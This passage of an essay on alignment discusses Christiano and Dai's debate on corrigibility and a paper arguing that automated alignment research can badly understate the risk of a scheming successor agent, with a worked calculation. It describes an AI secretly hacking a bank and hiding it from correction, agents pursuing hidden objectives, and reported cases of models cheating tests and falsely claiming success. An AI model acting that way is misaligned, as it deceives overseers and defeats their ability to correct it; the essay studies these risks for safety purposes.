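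Christiano replied that misunderstanding a request isn't the same as being incorrigible. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano considers this a failure of competence that developers can probably avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it. An AI that is too literal may make many mistakes, but it has no reason to work against the people who correct them. He hopes that there is a "basin of attraction" around corrigible behaviour, in which corrections keep making a system better. He agreed that Dai's concerns bear on whether a restricted system would be competent enough to start inside that basin.

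This reply works best for mistakes that people notice in time, because nobody can correct a hack they never discover, whatever the motive behind it. To tell the two cases apart, the overseer would also have to know why the AI kept the hack secret, which requires informed oversight. The scheme needs questions small enough to be safe and large enough to keep their meaning, and neither Christiano nor Dai could show whether such a size exists.

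### Honest errors, overconfident verdict

A group might keep its good aims and still make a disastrous mistake. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, argue this in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to make the next generation of agents safe. People and agents then use this research to estimate how likely the new agents are to be scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the new agents work on the generation after them. The plan has the same inductive form as Christiano's argument.

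Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents are not scheming, but the agents' research could still contain errors that nobody notices, because much of it depends on judgements that people make badly, such as how much a test on a small model reveals about a large one. Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Some errors will also be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models already fail in cruder ways. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

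A group can reach the wrong verdict by combining studies badly, even if no single study contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how such agents behave, together they are much weaker evidence than they seem.

Some invented numbers show how much weaker. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new agent is scheming, and a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong. A safe agent passes each test 90% of the time. A scheming agent passes 30% of the time if the theory is right, but 90% of the time if it is wrong, because the tests then can't tell the difference. Overall, a scheming agent passes any one test with probability

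0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36.

A safe agent is therefore 0.9/0.36, or 2.5, times as likely as a scheming one to pass each test, and every paper could correctly report this figure. The agent passes all ten tests. Someone who treats the papers as independent multiplies the ratios, gets 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, and concludes that the chance the agent is scheming has fallen from 1 in 5 to about 1 in 38,000.

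The correct calculation has to consider all ten passes together. A safe agent passes every test with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A scheming agent does so with probability

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035,

and nearly all of this comes from the case in which the theory is wrong. Ten passes are therefore only about ten times as likely from a safe agent, and the chance that the agent is scheming is about 1 in 41. The naive verdict understates the risk more than 900 times. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly change the correct answer, while a single study that tested the theory might change it a great deal.

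Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of amplified oversight don't solve this problem. Debate, for example, reduces a claim to a chain of deductions, so a judge can settle it by examining one link. But in a safety assessment, each part of the work produces a probability, and the verdict depends on how those probabilities are related. People may not know about every shared assumption, and groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do. An agent could pick out a few key papers to make the probabilities easier to combine, but the verdict would then depend on how well it chose.

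They suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, and testing whether agents can make good forecasts about related events. They also propose having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another look for them with AI help. They report no experiments of their own, so we don't know how often real assessments would fail this way. Scientists usually discover such errors through later work, but a developer who has already released a scheming agent may not get that chance.

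Christiano has said that his approach is meant to prevent intentional catastrophes, not mistaken ones. But a mistake during the induction can lead to an intentional catastrophe. If an honest group wrongly concludes that the next agent is safe, copies of that agent become the assistants in the next group, which no longer has the aims of the people who started it.
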